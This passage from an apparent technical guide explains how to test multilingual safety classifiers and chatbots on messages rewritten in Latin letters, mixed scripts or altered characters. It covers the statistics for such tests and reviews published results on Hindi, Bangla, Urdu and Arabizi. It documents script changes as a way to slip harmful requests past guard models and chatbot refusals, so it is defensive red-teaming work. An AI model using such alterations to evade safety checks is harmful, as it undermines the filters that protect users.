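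Readers can be careless, so Ye and colleagues recruited five online workers for each pair and asked them to click on the altered word. Removing tasks in which workers failed to find it cut the set from 2,120 texts to 1,707, and 1,339 of those passed the quality check. The workers kept 89% of the texts in which capital letters spelled out a second word, but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters. Without their judgments, a comparison of these alterations would have partly measured how many texts each one ruined.

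Even careful native speakers disagree. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of how further training affects safety in several languages, two native Korean speakers judged the same items. Their agreement was 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three readers per text is therefore a sensible minimum, and the tester should report how closely the readers agreed alongside the results.

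Language models can sort the texts first, but people should decide which ones to accept. The HaloGuard developers had a model check whether 30 translations into Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script, kept the original meaning. It rejected 29 that manual review and another check found accurate. In the multilingual testing exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the human annotator's judgment counted when it differed from the automatic judge's.

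### Running the classifier

The tester chooses one threshold before running any altered text, normally the one the operator uses in practice, and applies it to every form. Choosing a new threshold for romanised text would show how well the classifier could do if the form of each message were known in advance, not how well it does with a single threshold. Saving the scores as well as the labels shows drops that don't change the label. For example, if an alteration lowers a message's score from 0.95 to 0.55, the label at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but an operator with a threshold of 0.6 would miss the message.

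Guard models that write out their labels may label the same text differently on different runs. The tester can measure how often this happens by running the unaltered texts twice and counting the labels that change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against turning down a model's randomness setting just to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour being tested. Running each text several times and averaging the results is better.

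### Miss rate, false alarm rate and flips

Two rates describe a classifier's performance on one form of the messages.

*miss rate* = unsafe texts labelled safe ÷ all unsafe texts

*false alarm rate* = safe texts labelled unsafe ÷ all safe texts

The miss rate and the false alarm rate mean little without each other. A classifier that labels everything in Latin letters unsafe has a miss rate of zero on romanised text but a false alarm rate of 100%. An early version of HaloGuard had a milder form of this fault. Its developers had translated only harmful examples into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

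With a matched set, the tester can also count flips, which are changes in the classifier's label when only the form of a message changes. Among *n* unsafe messages, let *b* be the number that the classifier catches in ordinary spelling but misses when altered, and *c* the number that it misses in ordinary spelling but catches when altered. Altering the messages then raises the miss rate by (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*. The results should include both *b* and *c*, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the miss rate. If *b* is 60 and *c* is 58, the miss rate hardly changes, even though the label changes for 118 messages. The results should also include the number of safe messages that flip from "safe" to "unsafe" and the number that flip from "unsafe" to "safe".

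### Could the difference be chance?

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the flips. If the alteration made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split between *b* and *c* is from even:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. The "− 1" is a continuity correction, which makes the test more conservative.

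Statisticians disagree about whether that caution is wise. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. They advised against the corrected version and the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities directly, because both missed too many real differences. They recommended the mid-p version, which counts the probability of the observed split at half weight but is otherwise the same as the exact version. *evalci* (2026), a program library for comparing language models, still uses the exact version below 25 flips and the corrected one above.

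The choice of version matters mainly when there are few flips. One of the medical examples in Fagerland and colleagues has 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual limit of 0.05, while the mid-p version gives 0.035. With a hundred flips and a clear imbalance, all the versions lead to the same conclusion.

McNemar's test shows whether a difference is likely to be real but not how large it is. To estimate the size, the tester can compute a bootstrap interval. A program draws *n* messages at random from the set, putting each one back, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw has to take a message with all its forms. The program calculates the rise in the miss rate for this sample and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Contrastive Decoding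 for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes the same pairing for comparing training methods, with every method scored on the same resampled items.

Treating the forms as separate texts would make the results look more precise than they are. A set of 500 messages in six forms has 3,000 texts but only 500 independent messages. Miller measured this effect on a mathematics test of 250 questions in ten languages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, but grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

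Running many tests also produces false positives. Testing six alterations in each of five languages takes 30 tests, and we would expect one or two to be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no alteration had any effect. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which compares six language models on 1,497 shared questions, also recommends accounting for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

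### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 500 unsafe messages and adds marks to the letters of each one. The classifier misses 100 of them in ordinary spelling and 175 with the marks added.

| | Missed when altered | Caught when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in ordinary spelling | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Caught in ordinary spelling | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Total | 175 | 325 | 500 |

The miss rate rises 15 points, from 20% to 35%. Of the messages that change, 90 go from caught to missed and 15 from missed to caught, so McNemar's statistic is (75 − 1)² ÷ 105, or about 52. A bootstrap would put the rise at roughly 11 to 19 points. Two unmatched sets of 500 messages with the same miss rates would give a wider interval, about 9.5 to 20.5 points.

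The readers now report that 50 of the altered messages are impossible to understand or have changed in meaning. Of these, 40 are among the 90 messages that the classifier caught in their original form but missed once altered. The classifier gave the same verdict on both forms of the other 10. The tester removes both forms of all 50 messages.

| | All 500 messages | The 450 that readers accepted |
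|---|---|---|
| Flips to missed | 90 | 50 |
| Flips to caught | 15 | 15 |
| Rise in miss rate | 15 points | 7.8 points |
| Approximate 95% interval | 11 to 19 points | 4 to 11 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 52 | 18 |

The alteration still works, but only about half as well as it first seemed. Checking the statistics against the 3.84 threshold would not have shown this, since 52 and 18 are both far above it. Readers rejected 44% of the messages whose verdicts flipped to missed but under 3% of those whose verdicts were unchanged, as one would expect if the heaviest alterations defeat both readers and the classifier. Unreadable text therefore raises the miss rate as well as adding noise to the test.

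### A separate test for ordinary writing

The safe half of a matched set only shows how the classifier treats disguised harmless messages. People whose normal spelling contains marks and joiners need a separate false alarm test, made of unaltered text that people wrote that way. Examples are Persian with non-joiners, Bangla words such as র‍্যাম, Arabic with all its short vowels marked, as in children's books and religious texts, and everyday Arabizi with digits.

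A random sample of safe messages can't replace this test, because some of these spellings are too rare to affect the overall false alarm rate much. If 50 of 10,000 safe Bangla messages contain a joiner and the classifier flags them all, the overall rate rises by at most half a percentage point. That increase looks harmless even though nobody can use those words without being flagged. The test is even more important after a repair, because a rule that treats joiners or stacked marks as suspicious would lower the miss rate on altered text but flag more safe messages that use these spellings.

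Even a low false alarm rate can produce many errors when most messages are safe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports results on 29,053 chatbot responses in 17 languages, of which 16.6% were unsafe. The classifier missed 360 unsafe responses and flagged 1,482 safe ones. These counts give a miss rate of about 7.5% and a false alarm rate of about 6%, so the lower rate produced about four times as many errors. Unsafe messages are probably rarer on most platforms, which would make the imbalance greater.

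### How a careful-looking test can mislead

Like unreadable text, bad translations can inflate the miss rate. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers check 945 Chinese, Thai and Bangla translations in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in 66 more. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A classifier that labels this translation safe is right, but the test records a miss. Across the whole set, translation quality was only weakly related to the results, so such errors are more likely to distort the results for individual messages than to explain a large gap between languages.

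The original labels can be wrong too. The HaloGuard developers reviewed most of the English prompts that were labelled harmful but that their classifier had missed, and judged 77% of them harmless, including a request for a joke about men. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers were judging their own product by their own rules, so the corrected rate may be too low. Their review is still a good reason to have independent readers check the misses before anyone repairs the classifier.

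Safe messages from a single source can make the false alarm rate look better than it is. In BanglaShield, 576 of the 698 safe test messages are customer service requests that the researchers made from one collection of product reviews, using templates. A classifier could get nearly all of these right by recognising complaints about shopping, yet still flag harmless jokes, news reports or arguments about religion.

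An average across languages can hide one in which the classifier fails. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model had an average false alarm rate of 23.9%, but its rate was 68.5% for the Indic group and 62.7% for the Southeast Asian group. The average matches an equal weighting of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set whose only Indic language is Hindi and whose only Southeast Asian language is Thai. The two group rates are therefore almost certainly the rates for Hindi and Thai alone. Lower rates in the test set's ten European languages besides English kept the average down.

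The choice of baseline can also exaggerate the gap between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares these rates with an English false alarm rate of 4.3%, which comes from separate English test sets. The 22.5% rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean is far above that baseline, but almost the same as the 22.1% rate for English in the multilingual results. Most of the apparent gap came from using different messages, which a matched set prevents.

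## Testing the same message in native script, Latin letters and mixed scripts

Hundreds of millions of Indians write to digital systems in Latin letters, according to *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, 2026). They type "aap kaise hain" instead of आप कैसे हैं ("how are you"), and many also mix in English. A classifier that recognises a threat in Devanagari will therefore receive the same threat as input in several other written forms.

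### The variants to generate

The table shows the main variants of a harmless Hindi sentence, "I like this book a lot".

| Variant | Text | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | मुझे यह किताब बहुत पसंद है | None |
| Full romanisation | mujhe yah kitab bahut pasand hai | Every word is in Latin letters |
| One word romanised | मुझे यह kitab बहुत पसंद है | Only "book" is in Latin letters |
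| One word left in native script | mujhe yah किताब bahut pasand hai | Every word except "book" is in Latin letters |
| Code-mixed, two scripts | मुझे यह book बहुत पसंद है | "Book" is an English word in Latin letters |
| Code-mixed, one script | mujhe yah book bahut pasand hai | "Book" is English, and every word is in Latin letters |
| English in native script | आई लाइक दिस बुक अ लॉट | The words are English, still in Devanagari |

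Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, so the tester should ask several native speakers to type each message as they normally would, and keep each spelling as a separate version. A program that follows a formal transliteration scheme would write "kitāb", but hardly anyone types the line over the a in a chat.

When a test changes the script of only one word in an unsafe message, the tester should romanise the offensive word in one version and a neutral word in another. If the classifier fails only on the first version, it probably doesn't recognise the offensive word in Latin letters. If it fails on both, the mixture of scripts may be causing the failure.

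Code-mixing usually changes both language and script, as when "book" replaces किताब in a Hindi sentence. A tester can separate the two changes by adding two versions of the sentence, one with बुक (the English word in Devanagari), which changes only the language, and one with "kitab" (the Hindi word in Latin letters), which changes only the script.

An English sentence written in Devanagari needs its own baseline, the same sentence in Latin letters. A classifier that misses an English threat in Latin letters can't be expected to catch it in Devanagari.

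### Six tests in Hindi from 2022

HateCheckHIn, a set of Hindi hate speech tests by Das and colleagues, includes six tests of this kind. The team ran them on three classifiers, all from before 2025, so the scores are historical. Two were versions of multilingual BERT, a Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, which the team fine-tuned on Hindi tweets from two research competitions, HASOC and CONSTRAINT. The third was Perspective, tested in December 2021 with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives their miss rates.

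| Test | Messages | BERT, HASOC tweets | BERT, CONSTRAINT tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, fully romanised | 310 | 100% | 41.0% | 74.5% |
| Romanised Hindi with a slur in Devanagari | 160 | 100% | 41.3% | 90.6% |
| Devanagari with a romanised slur | 160 | 67.5% | 65.6% | 80.6% |
| English in Devanagari | 190 | 87.4% | 98.9% | 76.3% |
| English mixed with Hindi in Devanagari | 150 | 50.7% | 53.3% | 34.0% |
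| English mixed with romanised Hindi | 160 | 95.0% | 35.0% | 53.8% |
| *For comparison: hateful Hindi in Devanagari* | 3,338 | 30.9% | 46.5% | 30.3% |

The HASOC classifier missed all 470 messages in the first two tests. The CONSTRAINT classifier missed fewer Hindi messages in Latin letters than in Devanagari, but it caught only two of the 190 English messages written in Devanagari.

All the messages in the six tests are hateful, so the tests can't show false alarms. The CONSTRAINT version may have learned to recognise hate in romanised Hindi, or it may have associated Latin letters with hate, much as the early HaloGuard associated non-Latin script with danger. Testing it on a few hundred harmless romanised messages would have shown which.

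The 100% miss rate is also weak evidence of how romanisation would affect a classifier that worked in Devanagari, because the HASOC version could barely tell hateful messages from harmless ones in that script. It labelled 69% of the hateful messages hateful, but also 67% of the harmless ones. Many of its mistakes were on harmless messages that named a group, such as statements of affection for that group. It may have learned to react to group names in Devanagari, in which case romanisation removed what it was reacting to.

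The messages in the comparison row differ from those in the six tests, so the row isn't a matched baseline. The closest match is for slurs, because HateCheckHIn also has the same kind of sentence written entirely in Devanagari. The three classifiers missed 63.5%, 65.5% and 68.2% of those. Romanising only the slur raised Perspective's miss rate by about 12 points but hardly affected the other two, which already missed about two-thirds of the slurs.

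The tests are also less varied than the number of messages suggests. Das and colleagues wrote 113 sentence patterns and filled in each one ten ways, so the 150 messages that mix English with Devanagari come from 15 patterns. A difference of a few points between two rows could be due to a single pattern.

### BanglaShield: three forms of 2,049 messages

BanglaShield, published by Kabir and colleagues in October 2026, fills the main gaps in HateCheckHIn by including the same messages in every form and both safe and unsafe messages. It contains 10,245 Bangla prompts (messages to a chatbot) from six sources. The researchers used 7,172 for training, 1,024 for choosing settings and 2,049 for the final test. They labelled each prompt safe, offensive, harmful or severe. If the last three labels count as unsafe, the test set has 1,351 unsafe prompts and 698 safe ones.

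Each prompt appears in Bangla script, in romanised Bangla and in a code-mixed form. A language model produced the romanised form, with an instruction to change only the script. For the code-mixed form, a program translated the prompt, matched the translated words to the original ones and swapped in about 40% of the translated words. The new words were English in 60% of the prompts, Hindi in 25% and Urdu in 15%. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) lists six forms that Bangla speakers use, including dialect and misspelled text.

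Kabir and colleagues prompted six general language models to assign one of the four labels, and they ran three guard models that output only "safe" or "unsafe". One of the guard models, IndicGuard, covers English and ten South Asian languages, including Bangla (*IndicGuard*, 2026).

| Model | Miss rate, Bangla script | Miss rate, code-mixed | Miss rate, romanised | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanised |
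|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM, built for Bangla | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| **Mean of the six** | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
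| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

Romanisation raised the miss rate of all six language models, but the size of the rise varied widely. It was less than two percentage points for Gemma 4 and almost 39 for Command A+. Command A+ labelled 92% of the romanised prompts safe, although only 34% were. Excluding Command A+ lowers the mean rise from 16 points to 12. The table doesn't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do, because it includes none of them.

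The high miss rates in ordinary Bangla script may be inaccurate, because the researchers converted the labels of the six sources by fixed rules and did not review individual prompts. For example, they labelled everything in one source's "Mental Health" category harmful. If some of those prompts are ordinary requests for support, a model that labelled them safe was right. The instructions to the language models also named the four labels without defining them. These problems affect the comparison between forms much less, because every form of a prompt has the same label and the models got the same instructions.

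### Why code-mixing had little effect

Kabir and colleagues found that code-mixing raised the miss rate by only two points on average, and the accuracy gap was about the same whether the program had replaced under 38% of the words or over 46%. Their paper opens with an atypical example, a request that all six language models flagged in Bangla script but five labelled safe when it was code-mixed.

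This doesn't show that code-mixing is harmless. The program chose words at random from those it could match, so it may often have left the offensive ones unchanged. The range of 38% to 46% is also narrow, so the test doesn't cover messages with a single English word or hardly any Bangla.

Some replacements were also wrong. In one published example, a dissatisfied customer asks how to request help from a seller. The program replaced সহায়তা ("help") with the English word "for", so the question makes no sense. Kabir and colleagues warn that the code-mixed text may be ungrammatical, but this example contradicts their claim that it keeps the original meaning.

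### What happened to the guard models

PolyGuard and IndicGuard had the lowest miss rates in Bangla script after BanglaShield's own classifier, but their miss rates roughly doubled when the prompts were romanised. Llama Guard 3 seems to be an exception because it missed slightly fewer unsafe prompts in romanised form than in Bangla script, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 19.8%. With romanised prompts, it caught about 74 more of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged about 131 more of the safe ones.

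A simple score that accounts for both kinds of error is the percentage of unsafe messages a classifier flags minus the percentage of safe messages it flags. A perfect classifier would score 100 points, and one that flagged messages at random would score zero.

| Guard model | Bangla script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42 | 28 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 65 | 34 |
| IndicGuard | 59 | 32 |

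All three got worse by this measure, including Llama Guard 3, but in different ways. Llama Guard 3 flagged more messages, both safe and unsafe, and IndicGuard flagged fewer of both. PolyGuard missed more unsafe messages and flagged more safe ones. An operator could try to correct the first two by adjusting the threshold for romanised text, although that would not restore their ability to tell safe messages from unsafe ones.

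Even among the prompts labelled severe, PolyGuard missed 16% in Bangla script and 45% when they were romanised, and IndicGuard's miss rate rose from 16% to 52%. Llama Guard 3 missed about 37% in both forms, so its small overall improvement came entirely from the less serious categories.

Harmful answers increased less than the guard models' misses did. Kabir and colleagues had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts, and other language models judged the answers. With PolyGuard as a filter, the share of harmful and severe requests that received help rose from 19.6% in Bangla script to 22.5% in romanised Bangla. With IndicGuard, it rose from 16.5% to 22.6%. Harmful answers rose less than misses partly because Command A+ and TigerLLM often seemed not to understand romanised requests, so they gave less help of any kind. Kabir and colleagues also cite a test of South Asian languages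 in which romanised or mixed attacks succeeded less often.

### Training on one form and testing on another

BanglaShield includes a classifier as well as a test set. The classifier is an encoder based on MuRIL, a Google model for Indian languages, and is far smaller than the language models in the test. Kabir and colleagues trained a separate version on each written form and tested every version on all three.

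They scored the results with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, where 100 is perfect. A label's F1 score combines how often the classifier is correct when it assigns that label with the share of messages with that label that it finds.

| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanised | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
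| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanised | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The version trained only on Bangla script scored 87.2 on that script but 39.4 when the same messages were in Latin letters. The version trained on romanised text scored 80.2 on that form but only 44.7 on Bangla script. This suggests that the classifier needed to see a form in training to do well on it, and that Latin letters are not much harder in themselves.

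Training on code-mixed prompts didn't help the classifier with romanised Bangla, even though most of the prompts contained words in Latin letters. Those words were English, so the classifier was never trained on Bangla words spelled in Latin letters. Adding code-mixed messages to the training data may therefore not prepare a classifier for romanised ones.

Kabir and colleagues trained the main classifier only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The version trained on all three forms also saw three times as many texts as the others, which could account for some of its advantage. Neither limitation comes close to explaining the drop of almost 48 points.

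### Does the BanglaShield classifier really miss under 1%?

The classifier trained on all three forms missed 0.7% of the unsafe test prompts in Bangla script, 1.0% of the code-mixed ones and 0.4% of the romanised ones. The best guard model missed 30.3% of those in Bangla script. One possible explanation for this large gap is that the classifier partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from.

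The classifier could have labeled 1,267 of the 2,049 test prompts correctly just by identifying their source. Of these, 576 are customer service requests made from product reviews, all of them safe, and the other 691 come from three sources that contain only unsafe prompts. The classifier was trained on thousands of prompts from the same six sources, unlike the guard models it beat.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that this happens in classifiers of malicious prompts. The researchers could easily use the models' internal activity to tell datasets apart, and 28% of the strongest internal features in a Llama model were shortcuts that did not carry over to a dataset left out of training. They add that this doesn't prove the models' decisions depend on recognising the dataset.

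The false alarms fit the same suspicion. The BanglaShield classifier labelled all 576 customer requests correctly in every form, so all its false alarms were among the other 122 safe prompts. The published scores imply about 17 false alarms in Bangla script and 23 in romanised text. That is 2% to 3% of all the safe prompts, but 14% and 19% of those that weren't customer requests. An operator whose users write about more than faulty products should expect a false alarm rate closer to the higher figures.

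A fair test would leave one source out of training, then test on that source together with safe messages of a new kind. Kabir and colleagues report results by source, but their classifier had trained on all six. The experiment with separate forms is less open to this objection because every version had the same sources available.

### Machine-made romanised text

No native speaker checked the romanised prompts, so some may contain spellings that no Bangla speaker would use or understand. Kabir and colleagues report that no Bangla characters remained and that the words kept their order, but those checks would not detect such spellings.

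Automatic quality measures are not much help here. Sharma compared language models' answers in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Native speakers rated one model's answers 1.43 points higher than another's on a 12-point scale, but the two models' scores on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning differed by only 0.004.

Using a program to romanise the test messages could raise or lower the miss rate. Garbled messages would raise it, but a single program also spells more consistently than millions of people do, which could lower it. The BanglaShield classifier was trained on output from the same program that produced its test, so its score of 84.4 on romanised text may partly result from training on that program's spelling. It could do worse on messages from people who write "valo" where the program writes "bhalo".

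*Script Gap* (2025) tested how well language models sorted patients' messages in several Indian languages. Some models lost 20 to 30 points of accuracy on real Kannada and Telugu messages in Latin letters. In a control set with identical content in both scripts, the models' scores fell by an average of 5.4 points with Latin letters. Changing the script alone therefore lowered scores, but real romanised messages may also differ from native-script ones in other ways, such as typing errors and topic. Sorting patients' messages is too different from safety classification to apply these numbers to safety classifiers.

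A small study could answer this question for Bangla. Native speakers would retype a few hundred of the BanglaShield prompts in Latin letters, as they would in a chat, and the tester would run the same models on the retyped prompts and the existing romanised ones.

### Urdu compared with English translation

Urdu speakers write in a form of the Arabic script and in Latin letters. In *Unseen Harm* (August 2026), Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift asked five language models to label posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then to translate the posts into English and label their own translations. They counted how often the label changed, and how often a model labelled a post normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English. They call the second figure the "Missed-in-Urdu" rate.

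| Model | Label changed | Missed in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

Kara-Isitt and colleagues attribute these changes to script. But translating an Urdu post into English changes both the language and the script, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A model may recognize English insults better than Urdu ones, or the translation may make an insult milder or more explicit.

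To check how much the translation matters, they translated 125 posts into English with both Google Translate and NLLB-200, an open translation model, and had three of the language models label both versions. The two translations received different labels for 14% to 23% of the posts, about as often as these three models changed their labels between Urdu and English in the main experiment. Differences in translation alone could therefore produce changes on that scale.

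Unlike an ordinary miss rate, the Missed-in-Urdu rate is a share of all posts, including normal ones. It is calculated using the model's own judgment of the translation as the correct label, so it excludes posts that the model misses in both languages. There may be many of these, since all five models labelled 1,216 posts normal in the original that the datasets' annotators had labelled hateful. Nobody has reviewed those posts to find out whether the models or the annotators were wrong.

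Two of the five datasets that the study describes as Urdu script are in Latin letters. One contains romanised Urdu and the other mixes romanised Urdu with English. Together they supply about 40% of the posts. For every model, labels changed least often in these two sets, so the rates for Urdu in Arabic script alone must be higher than the table shows.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues tentatively suggest that Latin letters narrow the gap in safety. That would conflict with the Bangla results, but the two studies measured different things. Their Urdu study measured whether a model gave a romanised post and its English translation the same label, so a model that missed both would count as consistent. The study also used different posts, with different original labels, for Latin letters and Arabic script. Converting the Arabic-script posts into Latin letters and having native speakers check the result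 would allow a direct comparison.

### Languages with two standard scripts

Romanised Hindi and Bangla have no standard spelling, so a test of romanisation always changes how regular the spelling is as well as the script. A language with two standard scripts avoids this problem. Serbian is the best example, because people use both Cyrillic and Latin letters every day and the two correspond almost perfectly. "We have a class tomorrow" is Сутра имамо час in Cyrillic and Sutra imamo čas in Latin letters.

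No published test of a safety classifier appears to compare matched messages in two standard scripts of one language. The closest study for Serbian is *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, by Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025). They labelled 4,500 comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian and used them to test four language models, most from before 2025. They mention switching between Cyrillic and Latin letters as a difficulty, but they set out to score the three languages together and separately, and they did not match comments across scripts.

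Researchers have compared standard scripts on other tasks. Punjabi speakers in India mostly write in Gurmukhi, while those in Pakistan write in Shahmukhi, which is based on the Arabic script. In *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'*, Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina (2026) gave ten models 375 multiple-choice questions about pictures, with each question written in Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Latin letters. Each model's accuracy was 4 to 16 percentage points higher in its best script than in its worst. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly in Gurmukhi, but only 78% of them correctly in every script.

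Singh and colleagues conclude that pictures do not close the gap between scripts, though their results show that pictures can narrow it considerably. When GPT-4o received only the text of the questions, its accuracy was 74% in Gurmukhi and 62% in Latin letters, a gap of 12 points. With the pictures, the gap was 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4's largest gap shrank from 16 points to 7. A text classifier receives no pictures, so the larger gaps are probably the better guide to what to expect from one.

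*TUMLU* (2025) tested three models on exam questions in Turkic languages. All three scored 5 to 12 points higher on Kazakh in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, but their Uzbek scores never differed by more than 2.5 points between the two scripts. A large collection of web text that the researchers examined has 1.8 billion words of Kazakh in Cyrillic and none in Latin letters, while its Uzbek is split fairly evenly.

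*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the internal features that 30 Serbian sentences activated in Google's Gemma 3 models when written in Cyrillic and in Latin letters. It did not test the models' answers. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of features, the same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58 on average, and unrelated sentences scored 0.28. Rewording a sentence within one script gave about 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the words. The score for the same sentence in both scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

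That is a reason to expect only small differences between the scripts in a Serbian safety test, although overlapping features don't guarantee the same label. The test would be easy to build. Native speakers would label Cyrillic messages as safe or unsafe, and a short program would convert the messages into Latin letters. Converting in that direction is more reliable because each Cyrillic letter has one Latin equivalent, whereas Latin "nj" is usually one Cyrillic letter (њ) but is two in "injekcija" ("injection"). A third version without the marks on č, š and ž would cover the way many people type Serbian online.

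## Finding out why a change of script lowers detection

When a classifier catches a threat in Bangla script but misses it in Latin letters, there are two possible explanations. The classifier may be unable to interpret romanised Bangla, or it may interpret the text correctly but still not flag it, because nearly all the unsafe examples in its safety training were in other written forms.

The two explanations call for different repairs. A model that can't read romanised Bangla needs training on a large amount of ordinary romanised text, or a program that first converts each message to Bangla script. A few hundred labelled threats would teach it little beyond the words they contain. If the model can read the message, those few hundred examples or a lower threshold may be enough.

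Most experiments on this question tested chatbots and counted how often they refused harmful requests. A refusal differs from a classifier's label, so the results apply only partly to classifiers.

### Testing comprehension separately from refusal

A chatbot that fails to refuse a romanised request may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and complied. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, therefore measured comprehension separately. The study covers ten open models, five from 2024 and five from 2025, and 200 harmful requests in each of six written forms. The forms were Arabic and Arabizi, Hindi in Devanagari and in ITRANS (a formal scheme with fixed Latin spellings), and English in ordinary spelling and in "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with digits. The table shows how the models' average responses changed when the requests were altered, leaving out the rare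 unusable responses.

| Change of form | Refusals | Off-topic answers | On-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script to Arabizi | from 93.2% to 25.4% | from 1.2% to 64.2% | from 5.6% to 5.0% |
| Devanagari to ITRANS | from 92.5% to 31.8% | from 1.4% to 57.5% | from 5.8% to 8.7% |
| Ordinary English to leetspeak | from 98.0% to 47.8% | from 0.1% to 51.8% | from 2.0% to 0.4% |

In the comprehension test, Bin Safi gave the model an altered request and four possible meanings in the original script, labelled A to D, and recorded which letter the model assigned the highest probability. The model wrote no answer, so it could not refuse. Each of 50 requests appeared four times, with the correct meaning in a different position each time, because small models are often biased towards certain letters. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

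Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose the correct meaning in 78.5% of the Arabizi trials. Yet it refused only 5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic script.

Several controls make the 78.5% more credible. The wrong options were the requests most similar to the correct one in wording and length, yet accuracy was only 2.8 points lower on average than with less similar options. Bin Safi also checked that each model could pick out an exact copy of a request in its original script, and discarded the results for 6 of the 18 combinations of model and written form because the model couldn't do this reliably.

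The most informative control replaced the Arabic options with English ones, so that a model couldn't succeed by matching Latin letters to Arabic letters with the same sound. Qwen3-4B's accuracy then dropped to 56.5% when the request was in Arabizi, compared with 97.5% when it was in Arabic script.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the lost refusal is due to poor reading. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't understand, then

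*share understood* = (*accuracy* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

This gives 97% for Arabic script and 42% for Arabizi. If Qwen3-4B had refused the same share of the requests it understood in both forms, it would have refused about 41% of the Arabizi ones. Poor reading would then explain about 53 points of the 89-point drop in refusals, leaving 36 due to something else. Choosing among four options takes less understanding than answering a request, so the share due to reading may be larger.

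### What the models did instead of refusing

Most of the answers were off topic. If the models had understood the requests and only their safety training had failed, many of the answers would probably have been harmful. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 116 of the 12,000 responses, or about 1%, and in no more than 4.5% for any model on any altered form. Responses were limited to 96 tokens, but raising the limit to 256 in a smaller test increased the overall share only to 1.5%.

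Bin Safi concludes that the models can recover the meaning when asked to, but often don't while answering. This falls between the two explanations and suggests a repair that needs no training, in which the model first rewrites the request in its original script and then answers the rewritten version.

This raised refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and written form. It worked best on ITRANS, where refusals by Google's Gemma-3-4B rose from 34% to 86%. On Arabizi, which has no standard spelling, refusals rose by 6 to 10 percentage points in three models and fell slightly in two. Qwen3-4B was one of those two, falling from 6% to zero. The model could often pick out the right meaning from a list but could not write the request accurately in Arabic script. Accuracy in a matching task therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can convert the text.

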